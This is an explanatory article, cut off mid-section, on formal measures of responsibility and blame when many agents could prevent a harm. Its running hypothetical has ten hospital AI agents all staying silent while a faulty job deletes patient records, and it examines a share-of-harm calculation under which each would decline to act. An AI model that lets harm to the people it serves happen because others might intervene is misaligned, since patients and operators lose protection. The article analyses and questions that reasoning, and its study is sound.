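# Diluted responsibility among many agents who could have prevented a harm

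## The case of many bystanders and the ideas needed to analyse it

Diluted responsibility is the idea that an agent who could have prevented a harm but did not bears less responsibility for it when others could have prevented it too. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have long discussed this idea. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have proposed exact definitions of responsibility and blame, which give different answers to the same case. The interest is partly practical. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) argue in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* that a good account of blame in groups will be critical for designing autonomous agents that behave morally.

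Suppose a hospital runs ten AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on its computers without step-by-step instructions. A faulty maintenance job is about to delete patient records. Each agent can see the job and raise an alarm, and the job halts if at least m of them do. The agents have the same access and duties, and none can find out what the others are doing before it decides. All ten stay silent, and the job deletes the records.

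| Symbol | Meaning | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of potential preventers: agents whose act, alone or with others' acts, would have stopped the harm | 10 |
| m | number who must act to stop the harm | varies |
| a | number who did act | 0 |
| p | probability an agent gives to each other agent's acting | 0.2 |
| L | size of the harm | 100 |
| c | cost of acting, to the agent that acts | 10 |

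L and c are in the same units, and c might be interrupted work or the penalty for a false alarm. With p at 0.2, an agent expects about two alarms from the other nine. The number m has no default because it determines whether any one agent could have saved the records alone, which is possible if m is 1 but not if m is 2.

### Causal models and omissions

The formal definitions start from a structural causal model, which describes a situation by variables and by equations that fix the value of some variables from the values of others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives an introduction for readers outside computer science. For the hospital, let $A_i$ be 1 if agent i raises the alarm and 0 if it does not, and let D be 1 if the job deletes the records. One equation does the work:

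$$D = 1 \text{ if } A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_{10} < m, \text{ and } D = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Factors outside the model, such as an agent's instructions, its inputs and chance, determine whether it speaks or stays silent. These factors are represented by what Halpern calls exogenous variables. Once their values are fixed, the equations have exactly one solution. In the story, that solution has every $A_i$ equal to 0 and D equal to 1.

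The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a programming language. This direction matters for interventions, which make the model useful. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Setting $A_3$ to 1 shows what would have happened if agent 3 had raised the alarm, for whatever reason. Setting D to 0, as a technician might by restoring a backup, doesn't change who raised the alarm. Causes and effects are therefore not interchangeable in the model, although the equation looks symmetrical.

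An omission occurs when an agent does not perform an act it could have performed. A causal model needs no extra concepts to represent this, because the variable for the act takes the value 0. Halpern gives the example of a doctor who forgets to treat a sick boy on Monday. The variable for Monday's treatment is 0, and the boy's condition on Tuesday depends on that variable, so the missed treatment is a cause of his still being sick.

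This analysis runs into a problem if the hospital has 100 doctors, because any of the other 99 could also have given the medicine. In a model with a variable for each doctor, all 99 of their omissions are causes too. Halpern offers two solutions. The modeller can leave the other doctors out of the model, or can rank situations by how normal they are. Doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to somebody else, so on a suitable ranking only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. Halpern acknowledges the worry that the ranking gives the modeller too much freedom, since a convenient choice can clear anyone. Neither solution applies to the ten agents as described, because their duties are the same. If the hospital had made one of them the monitor, there would be a good case for singling that agent out, and much of the puzzle would disappear.

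### The but-for test and where it fails

Courts commonly ask whether the injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) formally defines an event X = x as a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and there is some other value x′ such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been set to x′.

When m = 1, setting $A_3$ to 1 brings the number of alarms to one, so the job halts and D becomes 0. Agent 3's silence is therefore a but-for cause of the deletion, and so is the silence of each of the other nine. An agent is pivotal when a change in its act alone would have changed the outcome. All ten agents are pivotal here, which is consistent because the test does not limit an outcome to one cause.

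The test fails when m = 2. If $A_3$ is changed to 1, there is only one alarm, which is too few, and the records are still deleted. The same holds for every other agent, so the test does not count the silence of any of the ten as a cause. The deletion is overdetermined, meaning that it would have occurred even if any one agent had behaved differently. A silent agent is pivotal only when exactly m − 1 others have raised the alarm; with fewer alarms, the deletion is overdetermined.

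Elections have the same structure. Chockler and Halpern's standard example in *Responsibility and Blame* is a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so no voter is a but-for cause of the victory, whereas in a 6–5 win each of the six who voted for the winner is one. They remark that people would ordinarily call the cause of the 11–0 win somewhat "diffuse".

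The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has a good case against the view that an agent who could have changed nothing is not responsible. *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio 2004) describes two workers at a chemical plant who must each press a button at the same moment to prevent an explosion. They sit in different rooms with no time to confer, and each goes on reading a magazine. This is the alarm case with n = 2 and m = 2, and neither omission passes the but-for test. If the second worker's failure excused the first, the first worker's failure would equally excuse the second, and neither would be responsible for the explosion that their two wrongs together led to. Sartorio finds that unacceptable and holds both workers responsible.

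She then changes the case so that a machine is supposed to press the second button, but it jams. The remaining worker, who still ignores the first button, is now responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself. An AI agent whose nine colleagues had all crashed would be in that worker's position when m = 2.

### Dependence under a contingency

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the but-for test by applying it in circumstances slightly different from the actual ones. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome would depend on it under some contingency, meaning some change to other variables. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes contingencies as changes that leave the outcome as it was but make it depend on the event.

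In the usual example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have been enough to burn it. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had occurred, so neither passes the but-for test. The lightning is nevertheless an actual cause, because the fire would have depended on it if the arsonist had not dropped the match. The same argument with the roles exchanged makes the match an actual cause. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, each passes the but-for test and is a cause without any such supposition.

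The two forest cases correspond to different values of m, the number of alarms needed to save the records. The deletion requires n − m + 1 silences. If m = 1, it requires all ten, as in the wet forest. If m = 10, one silence is enough, as in the dry forest. If m = 2, it requires nine, one fewer than the ten that occurred. In that case, if agent 7 had raised the alarm, the records would still have been deleted, but the outcome would then have depended on agent 3, so agent 3's silence is an actual cause of the deletion. The same reasoning applies to each of the ten agents. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the number of such changes needed to make the outcome depend on the agent.

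Not every contingency is allowed. Suppose Suzy and Billy, two children, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's arrives. If we could use the contingency in which Suzy does not throw, Billy's throw would count as a cause, though his rock hit nothing. The full definition has a further clause that excludes this if the model includes variables for whose rock hit the bottle. The clause makes no difference to the case of the ten agents, because no agent's silence pre-empts another's in this way.

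Halpern's 2015 revision changes some results, because it lets a contingency hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. The lightning and the match in the dry forest then form a cause together, and each is only part of that cause. For the alarms at m = 2, any two silences form a cause. There are 45 such pairs, and each agent belongs to nine of them. Nothing changes at m = 1, because all versions of the definition agree about but-for causes.

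Sartorio denies that either worker's omission caused the explosion. She argues that when the second button is jammed, failing to press the first cannot be a cause. If it were, a bystander who stays on the beach would cause a drowning that sharks would have kept him from preventing, and a doctor who does not operate would cause a death from an inoperable tumour. A worker's causal position is the same whether the other button jams or its operator ignores it. Sartorio concludes that neither omission is a cause in the original case either, and that responsibility does not require causation.

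The original Halpern-Pearl definition yields the opposite result for both buttons, because the equations are the same whether a machine or a person fails. Ranking situations by normality does not obviously help with the beach, since a sea without sharks is more normal than a sea with them. The difference between the jam and the neglect seems to lie outside the causal structure. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternative actions open to an agent out of their definitions, though they think moral questions require both. A positive degree of responsibility therefore measures an agent's place in the causal structure, and turning it into a moral judgement takes a further step.

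### Three claims under one name

"Diffusion of responsibility" is the usual phrase for what happens in such cases, and writers make at least three different claims with it.

"Diffusion of responsibility" can refer to three different claims. The first is that each agent's share of responsibility is smaller when others are involved, as with the voters in the 11–0 election. The second is that several agents are responsible for the same outcome at once, which is how Naumov and Tao (2025) use the phrase in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy to prevent it no matter what the others did, and they say a decision procedure allows diffusion if it can end with two or more agents responsible. When the US President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure,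 because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. The definition does not make either one's responsibility smaller. The third claim is that agents are less likely to act in groups than alone, as the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané reported of people witnessing an emergency.

The claims about shares and about the number of responsible agents concern how to evaluate conduct, while the claim about inaction concerns conduct itself. None of the three follows from another without argument. At m = 1, each of the ten agents could have stopped the deletion whatever the other nine did, so all ten are responsible by Naumov and Tao's test. But all ten are also pivotal, so no agent's share shrinks on Chockler and Halpern's measure. At m = 2, no agent had a strategy that was sure to work, so nobody is responsible by Naumov and Tao's test.

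Behaviour can also be unrelated to shares of responsibility. Each of the eleven voters has a smaller share than each of the winning six in a 6–5 election, yet all eleven voted for the winner. People in a crowd may fail to help for other reasons, such as assuming that somebody has already called for help. Naumov and Tao write only that diffusion "might lead to a bystander effect", which is about as much as a definition of responsibility can support.

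### Looking back and looking ahead

Halpern distinguishes responsibility for what has happened from responsibility for what to do next by which probabilities are used to assess it. If Suzy is deciding whether to throw her rock and wonders how much she would be to blame for a broken bottle, the relevant probabilities are those she holds before throwing. If she is assessing her blame for what has already happened, it makes more sense to use probabilities that reflect what she has learned since.

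In the alarm case, a is known only in hindsight, so an agent has to decide using p. Suppose again that m = 2. The logs show that no alarm came, so agent 3's silence made no difference, but agent 3 could not have known that before the event. It would be pivotal if exactly one of the other nine agents raised the alarm. If they act independently, the probability of that is 9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.30.

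Friedenberg and Halpern describe a hundred fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each thinks it very likely that ten others will, so each overfishes, and the fish die. If blame is measured by how much a fisherman could have lowered the probability of the loss, each one's blame is close to zero, although the group is clearly to blame. Their beliefs were not unreasonable either, since they came true. But the fishermen overfish for the year's catch, and their low blame, which is a judgement on what they did, plays no part in their decision. An argument that dilution produces inaction must also assume that agents weigh a harm by their own share of it.

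A lone AI agent would compare a harm of 100 with a cost of 10 and raise the alarm. If the ten agents accept that premise and m = 1, each counts only a tenth of the harm as its own, so it compares 10 with 10 and has no reason left to act. With an eleventh agent present, the cost would exceed the share. Since every agent can make the same calculation, it looks as if all of them would stay silent and let a loss of 100 happen to avoid a cost of 10. Whether they would depends on how the share is calculated, and on whether a share of responsibility is the right thing to weigh in a decision at all.

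## Degree of responsibility: when it shrinks and when it does not

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends on how far an agent was from being pivotal. Adding another agent who could have prevented the harm does not always change that distance. An agent that counts a tenth of the harm as its own is instead assuming that responsibility is a fixed amount divided among the agents present.

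### The definition

The measure builds on Halpern and Pearl's original definition of a cause. Take a model and fix the values of its exogenous variables. An event X = x is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and there is a way to divide the remaining variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and to choose a new value x′ for X and values w′ for the variables in W, such that two conditions hold:

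- (a) The outcome does not occur when X has the value x′ and W has the values w′.
- (b) The outcome does occur when X has its actual value x and W has the values w′, even if any of the other variables in Z go back to their actual values.

The values w′ are the contingency. Condition (b) prevents Billy's late throw from counting as a cause of the broken bottle. A further condition removes unnecessary parts from a cause, and it has no effect on single events.

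The degree of responsibility of X = x for the outcome is 0 if X = x is not a cause. If it is a cause, the degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must differ from their actual values, over all the choices that satisfy (a) and (b). Variables in W that keep their actual values do not add to k.

When a candidate wins 11–0, five of the other ten voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before any one voter's vote decided the outcome. So k is 5, and each voter has degree 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six supporters has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0 because their votes did not cause the victory. Chockler and Halpern also give a degree of 1/501 to each voter in a 1001–0 win and 1 to each of the winner's supporters in a 5–4 win. Supporters have the same degree in the 6–5 and 5–4 wins because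 only the margin matters. The degrees need not add up to 1; they total 6 in the 6–5 election and 11/6 in the 11–0 election.

### Silence among ten agents

The following formula for omissions is a derivation from that definition, for alarms that do not depend on one another. Suppose that a agents raised the alarm, that a is smaller than m, and that the job therefore deleted the records. A silent agent is pivotal only if exactly m − 1 others raise the alarm, and in fact only a did. The smallest change that makes it pivotal is for m − 1 − a of the other silent agents to raise the alarm, so k = m − a − 1. Condition (b) holds too, because with m − 1 alarms and this agent silent the job still deletes the records. The degree of responsibility of each silent agent is therefore

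$$\frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{1}{m-a}.$$

This requires n to be at least m, which means that the agents together could have stopped the job. Otherwise no agent's silence is a cause, and every agent's degree of responsibility is 0. An agent that raised the alarm also has degree 0.

Stopping the job would have taken m − a more alarms. The formula does not include n, the number of potential preventers.

| n | m | a | Further alarms required (m − a) | Degree of each silent agent |
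|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1/10 |

By this measure, when one alarm would have been enough to prevent the harm (m = 1) and every agent stays silent, each has degree 1, whether there are ten agents or a hundred. At any other fixed threshold, adding silent agents also leaves each agent's degree unchanged, as the two rows with m = 4 and no alarms show. This contradicts the common claim that responsibility shrinks as more agents could have prevented the harm.

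This is because an extra silent agent adds one to both the silences that occurred and the silences that the deletion requires, which leaves the surplus unchanged. The deletion requires n − m + 1 silences and n − a occurred, so the surplus is m − a − 1, which is k. When m = 1, there is never a surplus, however many agents stay silent.

Adding agents lowers each agent's degree of responsibility only when it raises the number who must act to prevent the harm. This happens in elections because majority rule ties that threshold to the number of voters. If the hospital's job halted only when a majority of the agents raised the alarm, eleven silent agents would each have degree 1/6 and 101 silent agents would each have degree 1/51. If the hospital added the ninety extra agents but left the threshold at six, the degree would stay at 1/6.

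The table also shows the error in the calculation that gave each agent a tenth of the harm. The agents assumed that any one of them could stop the job, but a tenth is the degree of responsibility when stopping it takes all ten. The silent agents' degrees add up to (n − a)/(m − a), which equals 1 only when n = m. So on this measure, dividing the harm by the number of agents is right only when every agent was needed to stop the job.

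An agent's degree of responsibility can also fall when the group as a whole does worse, which is harder to accept as a moral judgement. Suppose m = 4. If three agents raise the alarm, each of the seven silent ones has degree 1. If those three stay silent as well, the degree of each of the seven falls to 1/4, although they have done exactly the same thing. Sartorio's two workers are in a similar position. When both ignore their buttons, each has degree 1/2, whereas either would have degree 1 if the other had pressed. Each worker's failure therefore halves the other's degree of responsibility, while the full excuse that Sartorio objects to would remove it entirely.

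The result makes more sense if the degree measures how robust an outcome was. Chockler and Halpern propose using it this way to check computer programs. If a program must eventually satisfy some condition, and three of its states satisfy it, each state has degree 1/3, and the program can lose any two of them and still meet the condition. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. Similarly, 1/4 means that the records would still have been lost if any three of the silent agents had raised the alarm. This helps when deciding how many agents to fix, but it does not measure how badly any of them behaved.

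### Criticality, weights and the choice of variables

Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility", because a voter who decides a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have degree 1, though the second may feel that the responsibility is more diffuse. The same difficulty arises with the alarms at m = 1, where an agent alone in the hospital has the same degree as one of a hundred silent agents. Chockler and Halpern treat this insensitivity to numbers as a reason to look for a finer measure, and they mention work in progress on one that uses the Shapley value, an average of an agent's contributions over all the orders in which a group could form.

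A second reservation concerns agents who contribute unequally. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch, which can bear only 999 pounds, collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each of them degree 1/2 and note the intuition that the first should bear more responsibility. They propose giving each variable a weight and replacing the formula with

$$\frac{wt(X)}{wt(W)+wt(X)},$$

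where W is a set of minimal weight that satisfies the conditions.

The numbers in this example do not work. The porch would have survived if either person had stayed away, so both are pivotal and the definition gives each of them degree 1. Weights do not change this, because W can be empty, which makes the fraction 1 for both. The example would work if the porch could bear only 99 pounds, since either load alone would then have collapsed it. Each person would have an unweighted degree of 1/2, and the weighted degrees would be 900/1000 and 100/1000. Weights therefore separate large and small contributors only when the outcome is overdetermined. For alarms with m = 1, weights would leave every silent agent with degree 1.

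The choice of variables can matter as much as the weights. If a model of the 11–0 election has one variable for voter 1 and a single variable for the other ten votes, changing the second variable is enough to make voter 1 pivotal, so voter 1's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Similarly, in the alarm example with m = 4 and a = 0, treating the other nine agents as one variable raises agent 1's degree from 1/4 to 1/2.

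That model might be right if one controller decided for all nine and wrong if they decided separately. Halpern regards this kind of dependence on the model as an advantage, since it moves the argument to which model describes the situation better. But a degree of 1/4 has no meaning until somebody specifies who or what counts as a separate agent. At m = 1 the problem doesn't arise, because agent 1 is already pivotal and k is 0 in either model.

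### The modified definition of cause

Under Halpern's 2015 revision, a contingency cannot change any variable, so there are no changes for k to count and the measure needs a new formula. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) applies the revised version to groups that fail to carry out a joint plan. Each event in a cause has degree 1/r, where r is the number of events in that cause plus the number of variables held fixed. If an event belongs to several causes, its degree is calculated from the smallest r.

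The formula for the alarms still holds. Any set of m − a silent agents is a cause of the deletion, because their alarms would have brought the total to m and those of a smaller set would not. No variable has to stay fixed, so r = m − a and each silent agent again has degree 1/(m − a). With m = 4 and no alarms, there are 210 such sets and each agent belongs to 84 of them, but neither number affects the degree.

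Alechina and colleagues describe a plan that requires n tasks, none of which anybody performs. The n omissions together cause the failure, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/n. This fits their aim of treating each omission as less of a cause than it would be if it were the only one.

The original and revised definitions can disagree when one event pre-empts another. If the model of the broken bottle has variables for whose rock hits it, the original definition gives Suzy's throw degree 1, because holding Billy's miss at its actual value does not count as a change. Chockler and Halpern call this contingency somewhat unreasonable, since Billy throws perfectly and misses only because Suzy's rock arrives first. If the modeller rules it out, Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. The revised formula gives 1/2 without ruling it out, because it counts Billy's miss as a variable held fixed.

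The formula for the alarms can also fail if the agents influence each other. Suppose m = 4 and agents 2 to 10 are set to repeat any alarm from agent 1. If agent 1 had raised the alarm, the other nine would have followed and the job would have halted. Agent 1 is therefore pivotal and has degree 1 on both versions, not the 1/4 given by the formula. On the revised version, the other nine still have degree 1/4.

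Plans also raise the question of whether an agent had the chance to act. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, two contractors are upgrading a road. The first has to lay cables, but can't start until the second finishes a preparatory task. The second must also surface the road afterwards, and does neither job.

The cable layer's degree of responsibility for the failure depends on whether it would have turned up, which nobody can observe. If it would have, its degree is 0. If not, its degree is 1/3 and the other contractor's is 2/3, because the other contractor accounts for two of the three failures. The same problem arises when an AI agent stays silent because its connection is down. Its degree of responsibility depends on what it would have done with a working connection, and the log records the same silence either way.

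Alechina and colleagues prove that checking whether a degree of responsibility reaches a given value is NP-complete for monotone models, in which performing an extra task never makes things worse. Computer scientists know of no fast method that solves every problem in that class. If the plan can succeed in only one way, the computation takes polynomial time, so it is practical while a system is running. The degree is also easy to compute for the ten identical alarms, because one only has to count them.

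### How people assign responsibility in groups

Chockler writes that the degree of responsibility captures how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". The largest test that bears on this is an online experiment by Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015), reported in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*. They showed 208 participants in the United States committees of three or five members voting on a policy. They varied the members' parties, the party that supported the policy, the votes, and the number of votes needed to pass it. This produced 170 situations, excluding those in which most members voted against their party's position. Each participant saw 17 situations and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible particular members were for the outcome. Participants rated only members whose vote agreed with the outcome, which gave 250 average judgments.

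A policy that fails because too few members vote for it has the same structure as a job that continues because too few agents raise the alarm. In the vote, m is the threshold and a is the number of votes in favour. The match is imperfect because voting against a policy is an act, while a silent agent may do nothing at all.

At each threshold, participants gave more responsibility to members with a higher degree of responsibility, meaning those closer to being pivotal. But the degree and criticality, a measure of how much the group needed the member beforehand, together accounted for only 33% of the variation in the judgments. A model that also included how expected the vote was and whether the policy passed accounted for 62%.

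In that larger model, raising the degree of responsibility from the lowest in the experiment (1/5) to the highest (1) adds about 12 points to a rating. Going from a vote that all five members cast to one that only a single member cast adds about 22 points. Members who voted for a policy that passed received about 9 points more than members who voted against one that failed, with the other factors equal.

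Suppose a policy fails in a five-member committee. If one vote was enough to pass it, all five members must have voted against it. If it needed all five votes, a single member may have blocked it. In both cases, the degree of responsibility is 1 for each member who voted against the policy, but participants gave more responsibility to the lone refuser. Their judgments are closer to the common idea of dilution than the degree is. Yet the comparison doesn't show that responsibility falls with the size of the group, because Gerstenberg and colleagues measure how common a vote is by the proportion of members who cast it. For a unanimous vote, that proportion is 1 whether the committee has three members or five.

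Expectations about a person also affected how responsible participants held them. When a policy failed, participants held a member who voted against it more responsible if the member's party supported it. When the policy passed, party made no significant difference. This fits the earlier suggestion that the hospital could single out one agent by making it the monitor, since others would then expect that agent to raise the alarm.

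People might judge differently if they had to give something up than if they only gave ratings. Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022), in *Blame and Praise*, tested this with money at the University of Konstanz. In groups of ten, five voters chose one after another between a fair and an unfair way of dividing 50 points with five recipients, and the majority decided. In one version, the fair division gave everybody 5 points, while the unfair one gave each voter 9 and each recipient 1. A recipient who gave up an extra point could then punish or reward individual voters, depending on the treatment. Recipients stated in advance what they would do for every possible sequence of votes.

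Recipients punished those who voted for the unfair division. They punished them more if the result was still open when they voted, and most if they cast the third unfair vote, which settled it. Anselm and colleagues call that third voter pivotal, but the word had a different sense in the discussion of the alarms. In that earlier sense, if the unfair division wins by three votes to two, all three who voted for it are pivotal, assuming that the other votes would have stayed the same, and each has degree 1. If it wins by four to one, each of the four has degree 1/2, including the one who voted after the result was settled. The order of the votes does not affect the degree of responsibility unless the model includes it, but it clearly affected how much recipients punished each voter.

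The averages also hide disagreement among recipients. Anselm and colleagues found the same three patterns in punishment and reward: some recipients hardly punished or rewarded anyone, some concentrated on the voter who settled the matter, and some mostly went by how each person had voted. People seem to judge by several measures, so it may be a mistake to look for a single one that fits their judgments.

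The most damaging evidence against this measure comes from experiments on teams by Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, which Gerstenberg and colleagues summarise. Two team members both fail at their tasks, so the team fails. If one success would have been enough, each member was pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the team needed both to succeed, each has a degree of 1/2. Participants instead held a member more responsible when both successes were needed.

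To explain this, the researchers proposed that people also consider how critical a member was before anyone acted. They define a member's criticality as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{this member fails})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{this member succeeds})}.$$

A member's criticality is 1 if the team needs everyone to succeed. It is 0.5 if one success out of two is enough and the other member has an even chance of succeeding. Lagnado and colleagues varied both how critical members were and how close they came to being pivotal, and found that each affected people's judgments.

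The two measures move in opposite directions for the ten agents. The table shows both for the case where all ten stay silent and each assigns every other agent a 0.2 probability of raising the alarm.

| Alarms needed (m) | Degree of responsibility | Criticality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1 |

The voting experiment does not show the same reversal. When a five-member committee unanimously rejects a policy, the experiment's fitted equation assigns each member at least 5 points more responsibility if one vote could have passed it than if all five were needed, whatever one assumes about the probabilities. Criticality had a much smaller effect in this experiment and was significant only once the analysis also accounted for how expected the votes were. One possible reason for the difference, which none of the experiments tested, is that a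 committee member chooses how to vote, while a team member who fails may have tried to succeed. If that is right, the voting result is the better guide to agents that saw the faulty job and decided to stay silent, and the team result is the better guide to agents that tried to detect it and failed.

The number of potential preventers can affect people's judgments through criticality. When one alarm is enough, an agent's criticality is the probability that all the others stay silent, which is 0.13 with ten agents and practically zero with a hundred. The degree of responsibility is 1 in both cases because it depends on what the other agents did, not on what anyone could have expected them to do. Chockler and Halpern account for expectations in their second measure, the degree of blame.

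## Degree of blame: how expecting others to act lowers it

An agent that stays silent because it expects a colleague to raise the alarm risks that the colleague won't. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes this expectation into account, so it can fall as the number of agents who could have prevented the harm grows, even when one alarm would have been enough.

### Averaging over what the agent believes

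The definition starts from an epistemic state, which is a set of situations that the agent considers possible before it acts, with a probability for each. A situation consists of a causal model and values for its exogenous variables, so the agent can be unsure about the facts, about how the world works, or about both. A doctor may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, and may also not know what a drug does to people who have it. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility:

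$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times (\text{degree of responsibility in situation } s).$$

Suppose Suzy is about to throw her rock at the bottle and thinks four situations equally likely. In one, Billy has already broken the bottle, so her throw would cause nothing and her degree of responsibility is 0. In another, both rocks will hit at the same moment, and her degree is 1/2. In the other two, either her rock arrives first or Billy does not throw, and her degree is 1. Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8.

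Chockler and Halpern's main illustration, which they got from Tim Williamson, is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle is live. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman with mistaken beliefs can have any combination of responsibility and blame. For example, one who is sure he has blanks but actually has the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

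The degree of blame in this example is 1/10 because the shooters don't know whose shot counts. The hospital case would be like this if only one of the ten alarms worked and no agent knew which. Each agent would then have a degree of blame of 1/10 for staying silent, whatever that agent expected the others to do. When all ten alarms work, each agent is instead unsure what the others will do, and the degree of blame depends on how many alarms it takes to halt the job.

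### The ten agents before the deletion

The figures that follow are worked from Chockler and Halpern's definition, on the assumption that the agents act independently. Suppose that m = 1 and an agent stays silent. If any other agent raises the alarm, the records survive and the silence causes nothing. If no other agent does, the silent agent is pivotal and has degree 1. Its degree of blame is therefore the probability that all the others stay silent:

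$$(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

Unlike the degree of responsibility, the degree of blame falls as the number of agents grows. When p is 0.2, it is 1 for an agent alone, 0.41 for one of five, 0.13 for one of ten, and less than one in a billion for one of a hundred.

An agent with a degree of blame of 0.13 has a 0.13 chance of being fully responsible for a deletion, and a 0.87 chance that there will be no deletion. These degrees are not shares of the loss, since they add up to 1.34 for ten agents and would add up to 2.05 for five. In this example, an agent's blame falls as the group grows because the agent expects a larger group to make the harm less likely.

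When several alarms are necessary, silence can contribute to the deletion without being decisive. If a of the other agents raise the alarm, and a is less than m, the silent agent has degree 1/(m − a). The degree of blame is then

$$\sum_{a=0}^{m-1} \binom{n-1}{a} p^{a}(1-p)^{n-1-a}\,\frac{1}{m-a}.$$

| Number of agents (n) | Degree of blame, m = 1 | Degree of blame, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
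| 10 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

At m = 4, blame rises until there are twelve agents and then falls. Adding agents lowers blame only once there are enough of them to make success likely. With four agents, all of them must act, and a silent agent expects the other three to fall well short. Its degree of responsibility will probably be 1/4 or 1/3. With ten, it expects about two alarms from the others, so the group is likely to come closer to the threshold and each silent agent is likely to have a higher degree of responsibility. With thirty, it expects about six alarms, and the records will probably survive without its help.

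The same averaging applies to other kinds of doubt. An agent in the group of ten that thought m equally likely to be 1 or 4 would have a degree of blame of 0.30. In the road-building case from Alechina and colleagues, if there is an even chance that the cable layer would have turned up, its degree of blame is half of 1/3, or 1/6.

### Whose beliefs, and from when

Chockler points out that the probabilities in an epistemic state represent an agent's beliefs, not actual frequencies, so someone has to decide which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern consider three options: the beliefs the agent held before acting, the beliefs it should have held before acting, and the beliefs it holds after the harm. They cite the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, who observed that different legal theories have treated each of the three as relevant to responsibility.

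In one example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. Relative to what the doctor believed when she prescribed the drug, her degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that she should have known about a well-documented side effect and checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs she would then have had, her degree of blame is high. After the death, she will think it more likely that the drug kills such patients, so her degree of blame is probably higher relative to her later beliefs too.

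In the hospital example, suppose the agents could have read records of earlier incidents showing that each agent raised the alarm in only 2% of cases. The table gives the degree of blame of one silent agent out of ten.

| Beliefs used | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Held before acting (p = 0.2) | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Should have held before acting (p = 0.02) | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| After learning of the deletion, starting from p = 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 |
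| After also learning that no agent acted | 1 | 0.25 |

At m = 1, blame for the same silence is 0.13 beforehand and 1 afterwards. The deletion already shows that nobody raised the alarm, so the logs add nothing. At m = 4, the deletion rules out the cases in which the others would have saved the records, and blame rises slightly to 0.50. The logs then show that three more alarms were needed to make this agent pivotal, and blame drops to 0.25. A hospital that adopted hindsight to be stricter would therefore blame its agents less at m = 4.

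Once everything about the case is known, the degree of blame equals the degree of responsibility. In Halpern's firing squad example, each marksman's blame becomes 1 or 0 if they discover whose bullets were live, and stays the same if they never find out. Hindsight helps explain a failure, but it is a poor standard for judging the ten agents' decisions, because they had no way to learn what the others would do.

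According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly all theorists of these conditions take a backward-looking view, on which blame responds to something about the agent or its past conduct. They can still assess a decision by what the agent believed, or should have believed, at the time, rather than by probabilities formed after the event.

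Halpern suggests that the agent's actual beliefs matter for intent, but that the beliefs the agent should have had may be more appropriate for liability. Friedenberg and Halpern use "society's epistemic state" to mean society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe. The definition of degree of blame allows any of these as input, without favouring one.

### The chance of making a difference, and its cost

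Chockler and Halpern's measure leaves out what the agent would have lost by acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) include this loss in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom would have lived if Bob had acted, but people do not usually blame Bob for not acting.

They compare the act a that the agent performed with an alternative a′. The first step is to measure how much more likely the harm was under a:

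$$\delta = \max\bigl(0,\ \Pr(\text{harm if the agent does } a) - \Pr(\text{harm if it does } a')\bigr).$$

The second step reduces this difference if the alternative would have cost more:

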